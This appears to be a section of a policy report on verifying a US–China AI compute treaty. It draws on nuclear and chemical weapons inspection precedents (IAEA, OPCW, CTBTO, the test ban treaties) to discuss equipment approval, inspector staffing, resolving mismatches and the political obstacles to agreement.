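In the 1990s the IAEA began replacing its analogue surveillance cameras with digital ones. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, reports a single failure in 170 unit-months of field tests (the number of units multiplied by the months each one ran). The testers suspected that poor grounding caused the failure. The agency approved the cameras in July 1998 and started installing them.

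Over the next year some cameras lost their settings and changed the dates and times on their images. The designer blamed an oscillator circuit and released new firmware in December 1999, but upgraded cameras failed in the same way. In August 2000, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute bombarded a camera with neutrons and reproduced every symptom. Radiation inside the nuclear plants was corrupting the electronics. Nobody had tested for this because the IAEA's specifications did not mention radiation.

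An inspector might also take an image with the wrong date as a sign that somebody had tampered with the camera. Finding the innocent explanation took three years from the first failure, with two wrong diagnoses along the way. By then the agency had installed many of the cameras. The United States paid more than $500,000 towards finding and correcting the fault, in addition to what it spent on independent tests.

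### How existing inspectorates approve things

The IAEA's process for new equipment starts with a list of requirements and a prototype, which is field-tested at working nuclear facilities. Independent reviewers from a different country's support programme than the one developing the device then look for vulnerabilities, according to *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues. Before authorising the device for inspections, the agency checks its performance, reliability, data security, instructions and training needs. Equipment that will run unattended must also operate at headquarters without a failure, typically for 90 days, the usual gap between inspectors' visits.

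Authorisation often takes several years. The agency's current generation of cameras took more than five years to develop, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014). A scanner that images spent fuel under water took longer. Engineers began building its prototype in 2004, and the IAEA approved it in December 2017.

Even then, the agency has to decide how to use a device at each site. In the year to June 2025, it separately approved the routine use of remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates and a system of seals and cameras at a storage site in Brazil, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An approved network tap would probably need separate approval for use at each data centre, since no two have quite the same cabling.

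The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also tests the people who produce the evidence. It sends samples from its inspections only to outside laboratories that it has designated. Newcomers usually start with a competency test, and the organisation can pair them with an experienced laboratory for training (OPCW, *Designated Laboratories*). Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that in a full test, a laboratory receives six samples and has 15 days to identify any suspect compounds.

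To earn OPCW designation, a laboratory needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. It also needs accreditation to an international quality standard. The OPCW holds two tests a year, so a new laboratory needs at least a year to collect its three grades. It must normally keep taking a test every year. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them under temporary suspension, during which a laboratory receives no real samples.

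The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) certifies whole monitoring stations. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues describe how this worked for American stations in 2000 in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*. The operator compiled documents on everything from land ownership to spare sensors and staff experience. Engineers from Sandia National Laboratories tested the components, watched the station's data for gaps and held a mock inspection. Some stations had to run for at least three months before certification. A CTBTO team then visited and sent a list of problems, separating those the operator had to fix first from those that could wait. A different group made the final decision.

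### Who the inspectors would be

Two governments that limit each other's AI could send their own inspectors or create a neutral organisation to do the inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for precedents in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and an organisation's inspectors 5 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47 per cent of the time.

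They recommend a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a violator would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. That is reasonable, but a treaty between the United States and China alone would have only two inspecting parties, which favors mutual inspection.

Organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspected each other. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or little more than two for each, so it depends on cameras and seals between visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with site visits as a backup. Cankaya's network taps would suit this arrangement. But organisations' greater use of remote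 monitoring may largely reflect the practices of the IAEA and the CTBTO, so it is weak evidence that two rivals would need an organisation to run it.

In the database, all ten clauses that protect satellites and other national surveillance from interference, and all seven that ban concealment, come from bilateral treaties. An AI treaty could usefully include both kinds of clause. For example, if it banned hiding cooling equipment from satellites, building a roof to hide that equipment would be a violation in itself.

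Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. States have tended not to demand inspections of violators backed by a great power, and under a US-China treaty the violator would itself be a great power. An automatic trigger is therefore attractive, but today's sensors raise so many false alarms that inspectors would be travelling constantly. The trigger would have to be an anomaly confirmed by a repeat check.

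They see three places where the comparison with arms control fails. One is that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This matters much more for rules about what models can do than for a cap on training operations, which inspectors can count.

The other two differences, pay and speed, are harder to overcome. An IAEA or OPCW inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But 100 specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is small compared with the $3 billion of chips in a single site with 100,000 H100s. Many inspectors would also be counting chips and checking seals, which doesn't require a frontier engineer. Money helps less with speed. Chemical inspectors still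 largely use protocols from 1997, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. A five-year approval process would span two to ten such cycles.

### Standards, guards and spares

For the test ban, a working group of member states set the requirements and the organisation's staff checked stations against them. An AI treaty could divide the work the same way, with a joint US-Chinese commission writing the test standards and inspectors applying them. The commission would need to publish detailed specifications early. Herrington and colleagues report that data authentication caused problems at test ban stations partly because operators and manufacturers lacked detailed specifications.

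The test ban organisation hires contractors to build its stations and then pays local institutions to run them, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. Digital signatures and tamper sensors limit what a dishonest operator can do. More than one kind of station may also detect the same explosion, but a data centre's traffic passes only through its own taps. The prover's technicians could still do much of the installation and maintenance, but the verifier's staff would have to watch them, and both sides would have to share the guarding.

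Spares also need guarding. At the failure rate estimated earlier, a thousand taps would together need about one repair every three weeks. Engineers would have to authenticate and certify each spare in advance and keep it in a store that neither side could enter alone.

Inspectors could train on a model data centre and then take a test like the OPCW's proficiency test for chemical laboratories. Organisers might send each team six sets of records, some from honest work and some from disguised training, and allow 15 days for a verdict. A false accusation should lose a team as many marks as a missed violation. China and the United States already let outsiders grade their scientists in this way, since each has two OPCW-designated chemical laboratories.

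Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as currently low, because no central body has the power to demand one. Without one, inspectors would not know how many taps to order. The treaty should therefore require the first declarations well before monitoring begins.

### New chips and new software

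A test ban monitoring station needs revalidation after any change that significantly affects its response, its ability to detect events or the availability of its data, according to Bazarragchaa, Martysevich and colleagues in *Revalidation process for IMS waveform technologies stations*. Engineers from the test ban organisation write a report on the altered station, and a certification group reviews it.

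This rule makes sense for AI, but software in a data centre changes far more often than a seismometer does. If every release needed a 90-day test and the site installed one a month, the inspectorate would always have three tests running and would never be up to date. It would have to sort changes by their effect on the evidence. If a security patch left a model's answers identical to the last digit, the site could install it after an automatic comparison on a few thousand stored requests. A new mathematical library that changed the rounding would have to wait until the inspectors' emulator could reproduce the new results. For a new chip, inspectors would need another emulator, new recordings of permitted work for the current sensors, and probably some weeks of supervised operation.

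Old versions of equipment and software can also cause problems. Pepper and colleagues warn that after several rounds of upgrades an inspectorate owns many differently configured units, and may install one where it doesn't belong. Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues report in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* that the IAEA and its European counterpart used one program to review camera images for more than two decades, by which time it had become hard to maintain. Inspectors of AI who wanted to recheck a two-year-old record would need a working emulator that matched the chips and software in use when the record was made.

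### From a mismatched hash to a finding

Suppose inspectors audit 3,000 records a week at a large data centre. The prover supplies one record, a customer's conversation from nine days earlier, whose hash does not match the one the tap sent at the time. Under Cankaya's rules the prover has failed the challenge, but nobody knows why the hashes differ.

The computers in the evaluation room hash the data again, and the prover fetches its backup copy. If the backup matches, somebody replaces the damaged file and the case ends the same day.

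If the backup fails as well, engineers look for a fault. They can test the tap, but the prover should also have noticed any mistake nine days ago, because it can check the tap's hashes as they arrive. The parties could agree that the prover must report such errors within a day, before it knows which records the verifier will choose, and cannot blame the tap later.

Meanwhile the verifier draws another 3,000 records from the same week. Suppose ordinary faults damage one record in 100,000. If the first mismatch was a stray fault, the new sample has about a 3 per cent chance of containing another mismatch. If the prover falsified one record in a thousand, the chance is about 95 per cent. A second mismatch would therefore be strong evidence against random damage, but it would not exclude a common cause, such as a failing drive that ruined thousands of files. Damage from a failing drive should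 be concentrated in the files stored on it, whereas forged records are more likely to come from particular chips and hours.

By the end of the week the prover may have to disclose more. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps, from a request for clarification to closer checks of the suspicious area. After that, the tests could report more than a pass or fail, and more people could read the records, first the prover's own employees and then, if necessary, the verifier's. In this case the prover might release the power readings and job list for the hours in question. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's effectiveness to this kind of cross-checking among a state's declarations, the agency's own measurements and outside information.

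If the records are still inconsistent, inspectors visit. They count the chips, take the tap and splitter away for examination, copy the maintenance logs and look for extra cables. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those machines, but it would place a heavy burden on an innocent prover.

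The inspectors' report should state what they found, which explanations they excluded and what remains uncertain. A standing commission of experts from both sides could try to settle the matter, and if it failed, the two governments would have to decide. Referring a matter to a higher body does not guarantee cooperation. On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's Board asked for reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran told the agency the same day that an agreement the two had made in Cairo was no longer valid (IAEA (2026)).

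All this has to happen quickly. If the parties allowed one day to repeat the check, three to rule out faults, four for disclosure, four for the visit and two for the report, the process would take 14 days. If the false record came from the first day of the 29-day training run on a thousand chips, the finding would arrive after 23 days, leaving the governments six days to act. A 12-day run would have finished before the inspectors reached the site.

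### Malfunction or cheating

A verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating or a bug, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Accepting every claim of malfunction would weaken deterrence, but treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

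Inspectors can test some excuses against known failure rates. For example, a prover might blame a mismatch on a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip's memory. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of such errors, one of which found at most one per billion hours of a device's operation and the other at most 30. If those rates applied to each AI chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have about one error every two weeks at the higher rate and less than one a year at the lower. The true rate could be several times higher because each chip uses many memory devices. But the audit checks only a small sample of the work, so cosmic rays could not plausibly explain three mismatches in a week.

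This approach works only for faults that engineers understand. In 1999 nobody could have said how often neutrons upset the IAEA's cameras, because nobody knew that neutrons affected them. The camera case suggests that investigators will sometimes be unable to tell error from malice within three years, let alone 14 days.

The parties may therefore do better to base some consequences on the number of unexplained mismatches, without requiring proof of intent. With 3,000 audits a week and one damaged record in 100,000, a site would have one or two mismatches a year on average. The treaty could allow each site two unexplained ones. Further mismatches would automatically trigger extra audits at the prover's expense, and then a shutdown of the affected machines. A cheat who falsified one record in a thousand would use up the allowance in about a week. One who kept to the ordinary fault rate could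 hide the work of only about ten chips in a million. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties for a similar reason, to deter a state from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one.

The verifier also needs a limit. Each investigation reveals more of the prover's secrets, so a verifier could exaggerate its suspicions to learn more of them. The treaty might cap the number of intrusive investigations that one mismatch can justify, or require the neutral member of the evaluation room to agree that the fault is still unexplained.

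### What to put in the treaty and what to leave out

Amending a treaty can take years, so details that depend on current technology should go in a technical annex that the parties can change without ratifying the whole agreement again. The test ban treaty lists the coordinates of every monitoring station but leaves their specifications to the organisation. By February 2000 the draft manual for seismic stations was in its eighth revision. The OPCW's member states likewise set the conditions for designating laboratories through decisions in 1997, 2000 and 2015.

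An AI treaty could be divided roughly as follows:

| Treaty text | Technical annex |
|---|---|
| The cap on training and what counts as a violation | How to count operations on each type of chip |
| Inspectors' right to enter sites, and how soon | Current list of sites, cabling plans, approved equipment |
| Required detection probability and time | Sample sizes, tolerances, pass marks for tests |
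| Stages and deadlines of an investigation | Known faults and the test for each |
| Ban on concealment; who decides on violations | Procedures for repairs, spares and revalidation |

Drafters can leave too much to the technicians. Article IX of one draft AI treaty lets a technical division develop the means of verifying a ban on certain research, such as interviewing researchers, monitoring their whereabouts and placing auditors inside organisations. Few legislatures would ratify a text that let officials add powers like these later. Changes to a technical annex can also weaken a treaty unnoticed. For example, a small change in how inspectors count operations on a new chip might raise the cap by half. The treaty should therefore forbid any annex change that lowers the required detection probability or raises the cap.

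It is hard to decide what should happen when the two sides can't agree on an amendment. If a new chip may not run until both approve its verification method, the verifier can hold back a rival's industry by continuing to raise problems, but if the chip may run anyway, the prover has no reason to help develop the method. A compromise would be to let a few thousand of the new chips run under stricter physical controls after a fixed period, say 90 days, and to allow more only when the method is ready.

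### A trial period

A trial would let both sides learn which faults are common before one could cause a crisis. Equipment might run for six months at a few sites in each country, and no result would count as a violation. That is about twice as long as the IAEA's test of unattended equipment, because the trial should last long enough to include at least one major software release and some chip replacements.

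Each government would also plant incidents at its own sites without telling the inspectors on duty. Some would be disguised training runs and others would be real faults, such as a damaged drive. The inspectors would have to find the incidents and tell the two kinds apart. If they judged 60 independent incidents correctly, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that their error rate on such incidents was below about 5 per cent.

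A prover could cause extra faults during the trial so that the parties set a generous allowance for unexplained mismatches. The parties could guard against this by basing the allowance on the country whose sites had fewer mismatches. A prover might also comply for six months and cheat afterwards, which is a good reason to keep planting incidents for as long as the treaty lasts, much as the OPCW keeps testing its laboratories.

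The parties would have to decide whether the cap applied during the trial. If it did, they would be relying on equipment they hadn't yet approved, along with chip counts and satellites. If it didn't, a thousand chips could complete six runs of 10²⁴ operations before the trial ended. A fixed end date would matter either way, since the nuclear test ban's monitoring network has operated provisionally for decades while its treaty still hasn't entered into force.

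## What tested technology did and did not do for past treaties

Many people who work on AI verification hope that good equipment will help bring about a treaty. In Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of IFP gives two nuclear examples in which he thinks technology made agreement possible: an X-ray scanner for missile factories and the seismic network behind the complete ban on nuclear tests. Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that the available technology did limit nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles were political. Two treaties on nuclear testing, one ratified and one not, help decide between these views.

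### Sixteen years from signature to ratification

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the two leaders had failed to agree on missiles and wanted something to sign. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 after hearing overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could easily have monitored any of the three limits, and the choice of 150 mainly protected the American weapons programme.

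To estimate the yield of a Soviet test, American seismologists measured the first waves to arrive at stations around the world and worked out a magnitude. They then converted it to a yield with a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

The values of A and B came from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so the same explosion looks bigger there. The correction was meant to allow for this. Americans had known about the problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

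In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. The next year its scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating a Soviet test. Tests near the limit therefore still looked like violations, and from 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the failure to account properly for geology. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still came out above the limit, but no more than random error would explain.

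The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests in each distinct testing area, which would have settled the correction. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and opponents gave the uncertainty about the correction as their reason not to ratify. The two sides did not exchange the data until 1988. Negotiators of an AI treaty could face the same problem, because an electrical current sensor tuned on Nvidia chips might misread Chinese ones. They should exchange reference recordings before anyone signs.

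American officials described seismology as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. This was possible but very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both going undetected was about one in 1,600. Panda's advice to avoid worst-case thinking in verification applies here.

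Seismologists could also have combined estimates from several kinds of wave. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods each accurate to within a factor of two would have given a combined factor of about 1.5. The US government never formally combined them, so policymakers kept hearing the older figure.

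Some experts thought the doubts were justified. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, concluded that remote seismology was not accurate enough for effective verification. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the same factor of two, reasoning that a series of large tests would be detected and that one test slightly over the limit would gain the Soviet Union little.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

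President Reagan wanted to replace seismology with an American method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. Engineers then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

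The administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. This accuracy required precise knowledge of the site, because an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate.

The two governments tried their methods together that year. Soviet scientists measured the yield of a test in Nevada on 17 August, and the Americans measured one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test, which would have made it a violation. Soviet seismologists, using the method that Washington considered unreliable, got 140, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test had conformed to the limit. This was reasonable,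 because 163 is only 16 per cent above 140 and CORRTEX had a claimed error of 30 per cent. Outsiders could not make the same comparison for the Kazakhstan test, because the US government refused to release the yield even though Moscow had agreed to its release.

The two countries then completed new verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. The experiment probably helped, because it let an administration that had based its case on CORRTEX show that the Soviet Union would accept the method.

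Much else had changed by then. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. In 1986 he let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, put three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. A Soviet official later said that negotiators had not wanted to offend Reagan and Bush while larger agreements on strategic weapons and conventional forces were within reach. The treaty had also become easier to accept, because both countries had used the two years before it took effect to test bigger warheads, and more accurate missiles had since made high yields less important.

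Van der Vink and Paine also argue that officials used the debate over verification to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole beside an announced explosion, so it cannot help detect secret explosions. Paine worked for the group that had installed the stations and favoured a ban, which is a reason for caution about this account. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban, confirmed part of it in 1988, when he wrote that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because time spent on it made a complete ban easier to put off.

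In the 14 years between the treaty's effective date and its ratification, the two countries conducted nearly 500 underground tests, and both said they were observing the limit. Better measurement is unlikely to have been essential to the agreement, since both sides were already keeping it.

### A working network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the required consensus in August 1996, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text the following month, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a medical movement against nuclear weapons. President Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

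The treaty takes effect only if all 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not one of the 44.

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and one "present". Supporters were 19 votes short of a two-thirds majority. The vote followed party lines almost exactly and came after only a few days of debate.

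Opponents argued that a country could cheat by hiding very small tests or by muffling a larger one in a big underground cavity. They also doubted that the United States could keep its own warheads reliable without testing, since the programme of computer simulations and laboratory experiments meant to replace tests was still new. Supporters replied that seismographs would catch any test large enough to matter militarily, and that a ban would preserve the United States' advantage in knowledge because it had carried out more tests than anyone else. In 1999 the monitoring network was mostly unbuilt, and a senator could reasonably have wanted to see it work before voting for the treaty.

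Scientists have since answered much of the technical case against the treaty. In 2002 a panel of the National Academies found that the completed network could detect explosions in hard rock as small as about a tenth of a kiloton across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa. A country that muffled the explosion might hide a test of one or two kilotons. A second panel reported in 2012 that monitoring had improved further, and that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing if it paid for the necessary work. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security points out in the Center for Humane Technology interview that the network detected all six North Korean tests. The first, in 2006, was smaller than a kiloton.

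The Senate has not voted again. If doubts about verification had been the main obstacle, 27 years of progress should have led to at least a second attempt. The objection about American warheads seems to have mattered more. Proof that rivals have stopped testing does not persuade a government that wants to keep the option of testing its own weapons.

Fist is more hopeful, noting that no country that signed the treaty has tested since. The network may well help by making tests likely to be discovered, but it has not ended suspicion. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. Seismographs cannot rule out the smallest explosions. Inspectors at a suspected site could do better,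 but the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force, so the missing ratifications also weaken its verification. The network also depends on continued government funding, and *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that funding problems now threaten it.

### Inspections reveal more than cheating

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the general explanation is a transparency–security trade-off. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. A country could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it usually refuses because they would also learn how to attack it.

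They express it in a model of two states, in which one might arm secretly and the other offers it benefits for not doing so. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the first state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice one that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance, G is the gain from success compared with being punished, and k is the programme's cost. The bracketed term is the total chance of exposure, because a programme that succeeds also becomes known.

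In an invented example, λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right-hand side is then 5, and monitors need at least a 44 per cent chance of noticing the programme. If inspections could raise τ to 60 per cent before the inspectors' government learned so much that it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the agreement, any level of access that put τ between 44 and 60 per cent would work. If G rises to 80, τ has to reach 67 per cent, and no level of access satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that without an upper limit on access, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the host could admit more inspectors.

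By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. Saddam also lived there, so inspections could have exposed him to the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

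The great powers had met the same difficulty between the world wars. They limited battleships by treaty without any inspections, because a ship takes years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors might have checked for this, but Britain did not want them to discover how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

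Technology sometimes eased the problem. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit the success of similar talks in 1972 to satellites, which could by then count missile silos from space. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed permanent monitoring at only one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, Fist explains, an X-ray scanner measured the diameter of missiles leaving by rail, which showed whether they were banned without revealing the rest of their design.

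These are the best examples for the view that technology leads to agreement, but politics also changed between the two rounds of missile talks. The Soviet leadership came to believe that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's theory has a hard time explaining the complete test ban. A seismograph in another country reveals hardly any secrets, yet the treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs. They also infer the severity of a trade-off largely from officials' statements, and officials who dislike a treaty have good reason to exaggerate the danger of spying. The theory describes a serious obstacle, but probably not the only common one.

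For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would find. Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to be easier to open than military bases, which is encouraging because companies own most large data centres. But the most valuable secret in a data centre may be the model itself. AI chips also resemble the interwar aircraft factories. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that a technology is hardest to limit when its military and civilian uses look alike and both the armed forces and the economy depend on it. AI chips seem to be becoming such a technology.

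### A leader that expects to stay ahead

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and concludes that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse. Suppose a prover agrees to release hourly power readings so that the verifier can look for hidden training. Better AI soon lets the verifier infer from those readings when the prover's next model will be ready, so the prover insists on releasing only daily averages. Opponents in the verifier's legislature then cite the averages as proof that the treaty is unverifiable and demand more access, and the same dispute can recur each time analysis improves.

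Daley's pact, which would give each side warning of the other's large training runs, makes sense if both expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a small lead will last. If a large lead might become permanent, the country behind would welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no reason to accept it. Nuclear arms control was possible partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. Countries racing for a permanent lead in AI may not share such a belief.

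Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values a lasting monopoly at 1,000 and thinks secrecy adds five percentage points to its chance of getting one. Monitoring would then lose it 50 in expected value, so it would gain overall only if advance warning of its rival's progress were worth more than 50. A more accurate network tap would not reduce that loss.

Coe and Vaynman's result that the size of the prize alone never rules out an agreement may not apply to AI. Their model treats arming as pure waste, so stopping saves money that both sides can share. But training an AI model also creates products that people pay for. A cap can therefore leave both countries poorer than a race would, unless they believe the race is dangerous, and there may be no shared savings to pay for an agreement.

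The leader's refusal depends on its beliefs, though, which can change. A government that stopped expecting its lead to last would have more use for warning. MIRI fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers. If officials in the leading country came to share that fear, they would no longer see a prize to win, and they would want limits on their own companies as well as their rival's.

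### What two governments could sign today

Governments have often signed treaties before the tools to verify them were ready. The X-ray scanner for the missile treaty did not enter service until 1990, more than two years after the treaty was signed, so the negotiators in 1987 needed only a credible plan for it. States signed the comprehensive test ban before most of its monitoring stations existed. The threshold test ban treaty provided for a calibration that did not happen until 14 years later.

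*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, makes the strongest argument that an AI treaty need not wait for tested technology either. They would use access to make up for missing technology, and they think many agreements are feasible even if they are needed very soon. The table gives some examples based on their discussion and adds the likely drawbacks.

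| Missing technology | What could replace it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that securely report their location | Inspectors who count chips, and cameras that watch for removals | Disclosure of how many chips there are and how they are arranged |
| Sensors that reliably recognise training | Temporary access to the code of sample jobs, so that verifiers can learn each job's power pattern | Disclosure of software and methods |
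| Trusted records of what chips computed | Slower cables between groups of chips, or no power at all | Lost computing |
| A sure way to find secret sites | Satellites, interviews with staff, rewards for whistleblowers | Exposure of other secrets that staff know |

Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests they must, because every extra inspector might learn something useful to an enemy. Technology is most valuable where it lets a government prove the same thing while revealing less.

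The inspectors themselves would be cheap. Fist estimates that the world has about 20 million AI chips and that 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that they were all where they should be. The IAEA carries out about a third as many inspections. If each visit took two inspectors three days, the work would need about 300 people. At the top of the IAEA's pay range, their salaries would total $39 million a year, and travel and support might bring the cost to $120 million.

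However, if each inspection checked one randomly chosen chip, then after 10,000 successful checks there could still be about 4,600 missing chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days. Checking a full rack on each visit would give a much tighter limit on the number missing, but inspectors would still know only where the chips were.

Today's verifiers would often have to insist on switching the chips off to be sure they weren't training a forbidden model. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts five years loses $6,000 of value each year, so idling a site with 100,000 of them would waste $600 million a year, about five times the cost of the whole inspectorate. If all 20 million chips were worth as much, idling a tenth of them would waste $12 billion a year. Saved electricity would offset a little of this, but the owners would also lose their profits.

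Coe and Vaynman mention a similar choice in the interwar period. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, and spies could have checked compliance without inspections, but the civilian economy would have lost the benefit of those vehicles.

A treaty might need fewer idle chips if it also used security features that chips already have. Fist thinks these features, combined with inspections, could support a rough system within 12 months, but warns that a determined cheat could easily break it. Egan expects that making the equipment hard to tamper with will take well over a year. Even if their design were finished today, new chips would take at least a year to enter production and another to make up most of the world's stock.

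### Whether early research makes agreement likelier

MIRI argues that research done now would make verification sturdier and its trade-offs less costly. The figures above support the point about cost. Fist believes that fewer than 50 people work on the engineering. Employing 50 people at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, and their work would save many times that if it let a single site of 100,000 chips keep running during an agreement.

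Research may also make agreement more likely, but this is less certain. Harack and colleagues think that investing in verification today can shape what is politically possible later, and the satellites of the 1970s are good evidence for this. But Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. The Trilateral Initiative produced a workable method that neither government went on to use. Research seems to make agreement possible when two governments already want one but are held back by the access it requires.

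That situation can arise suddenly. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. In 1974 two leaders who needed something to sign settled the threshold treaty's main number overnight. If an American and a Chinese president were in the same position, they could use a design that engineers had already tested, but they would be unlikely to have two years to wait for a new chip. Panda recommends preparing the technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely.

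Research can also become an excuse for delay, as Gaffney's remarks about CORRTEX show. Governments could guard against this by starting with many inspectors and some idle chips, and reducing both as better equipment passed its tests. Companies would have a financial reason to help the engineers, since each device that passed would let them switch more chips back on.
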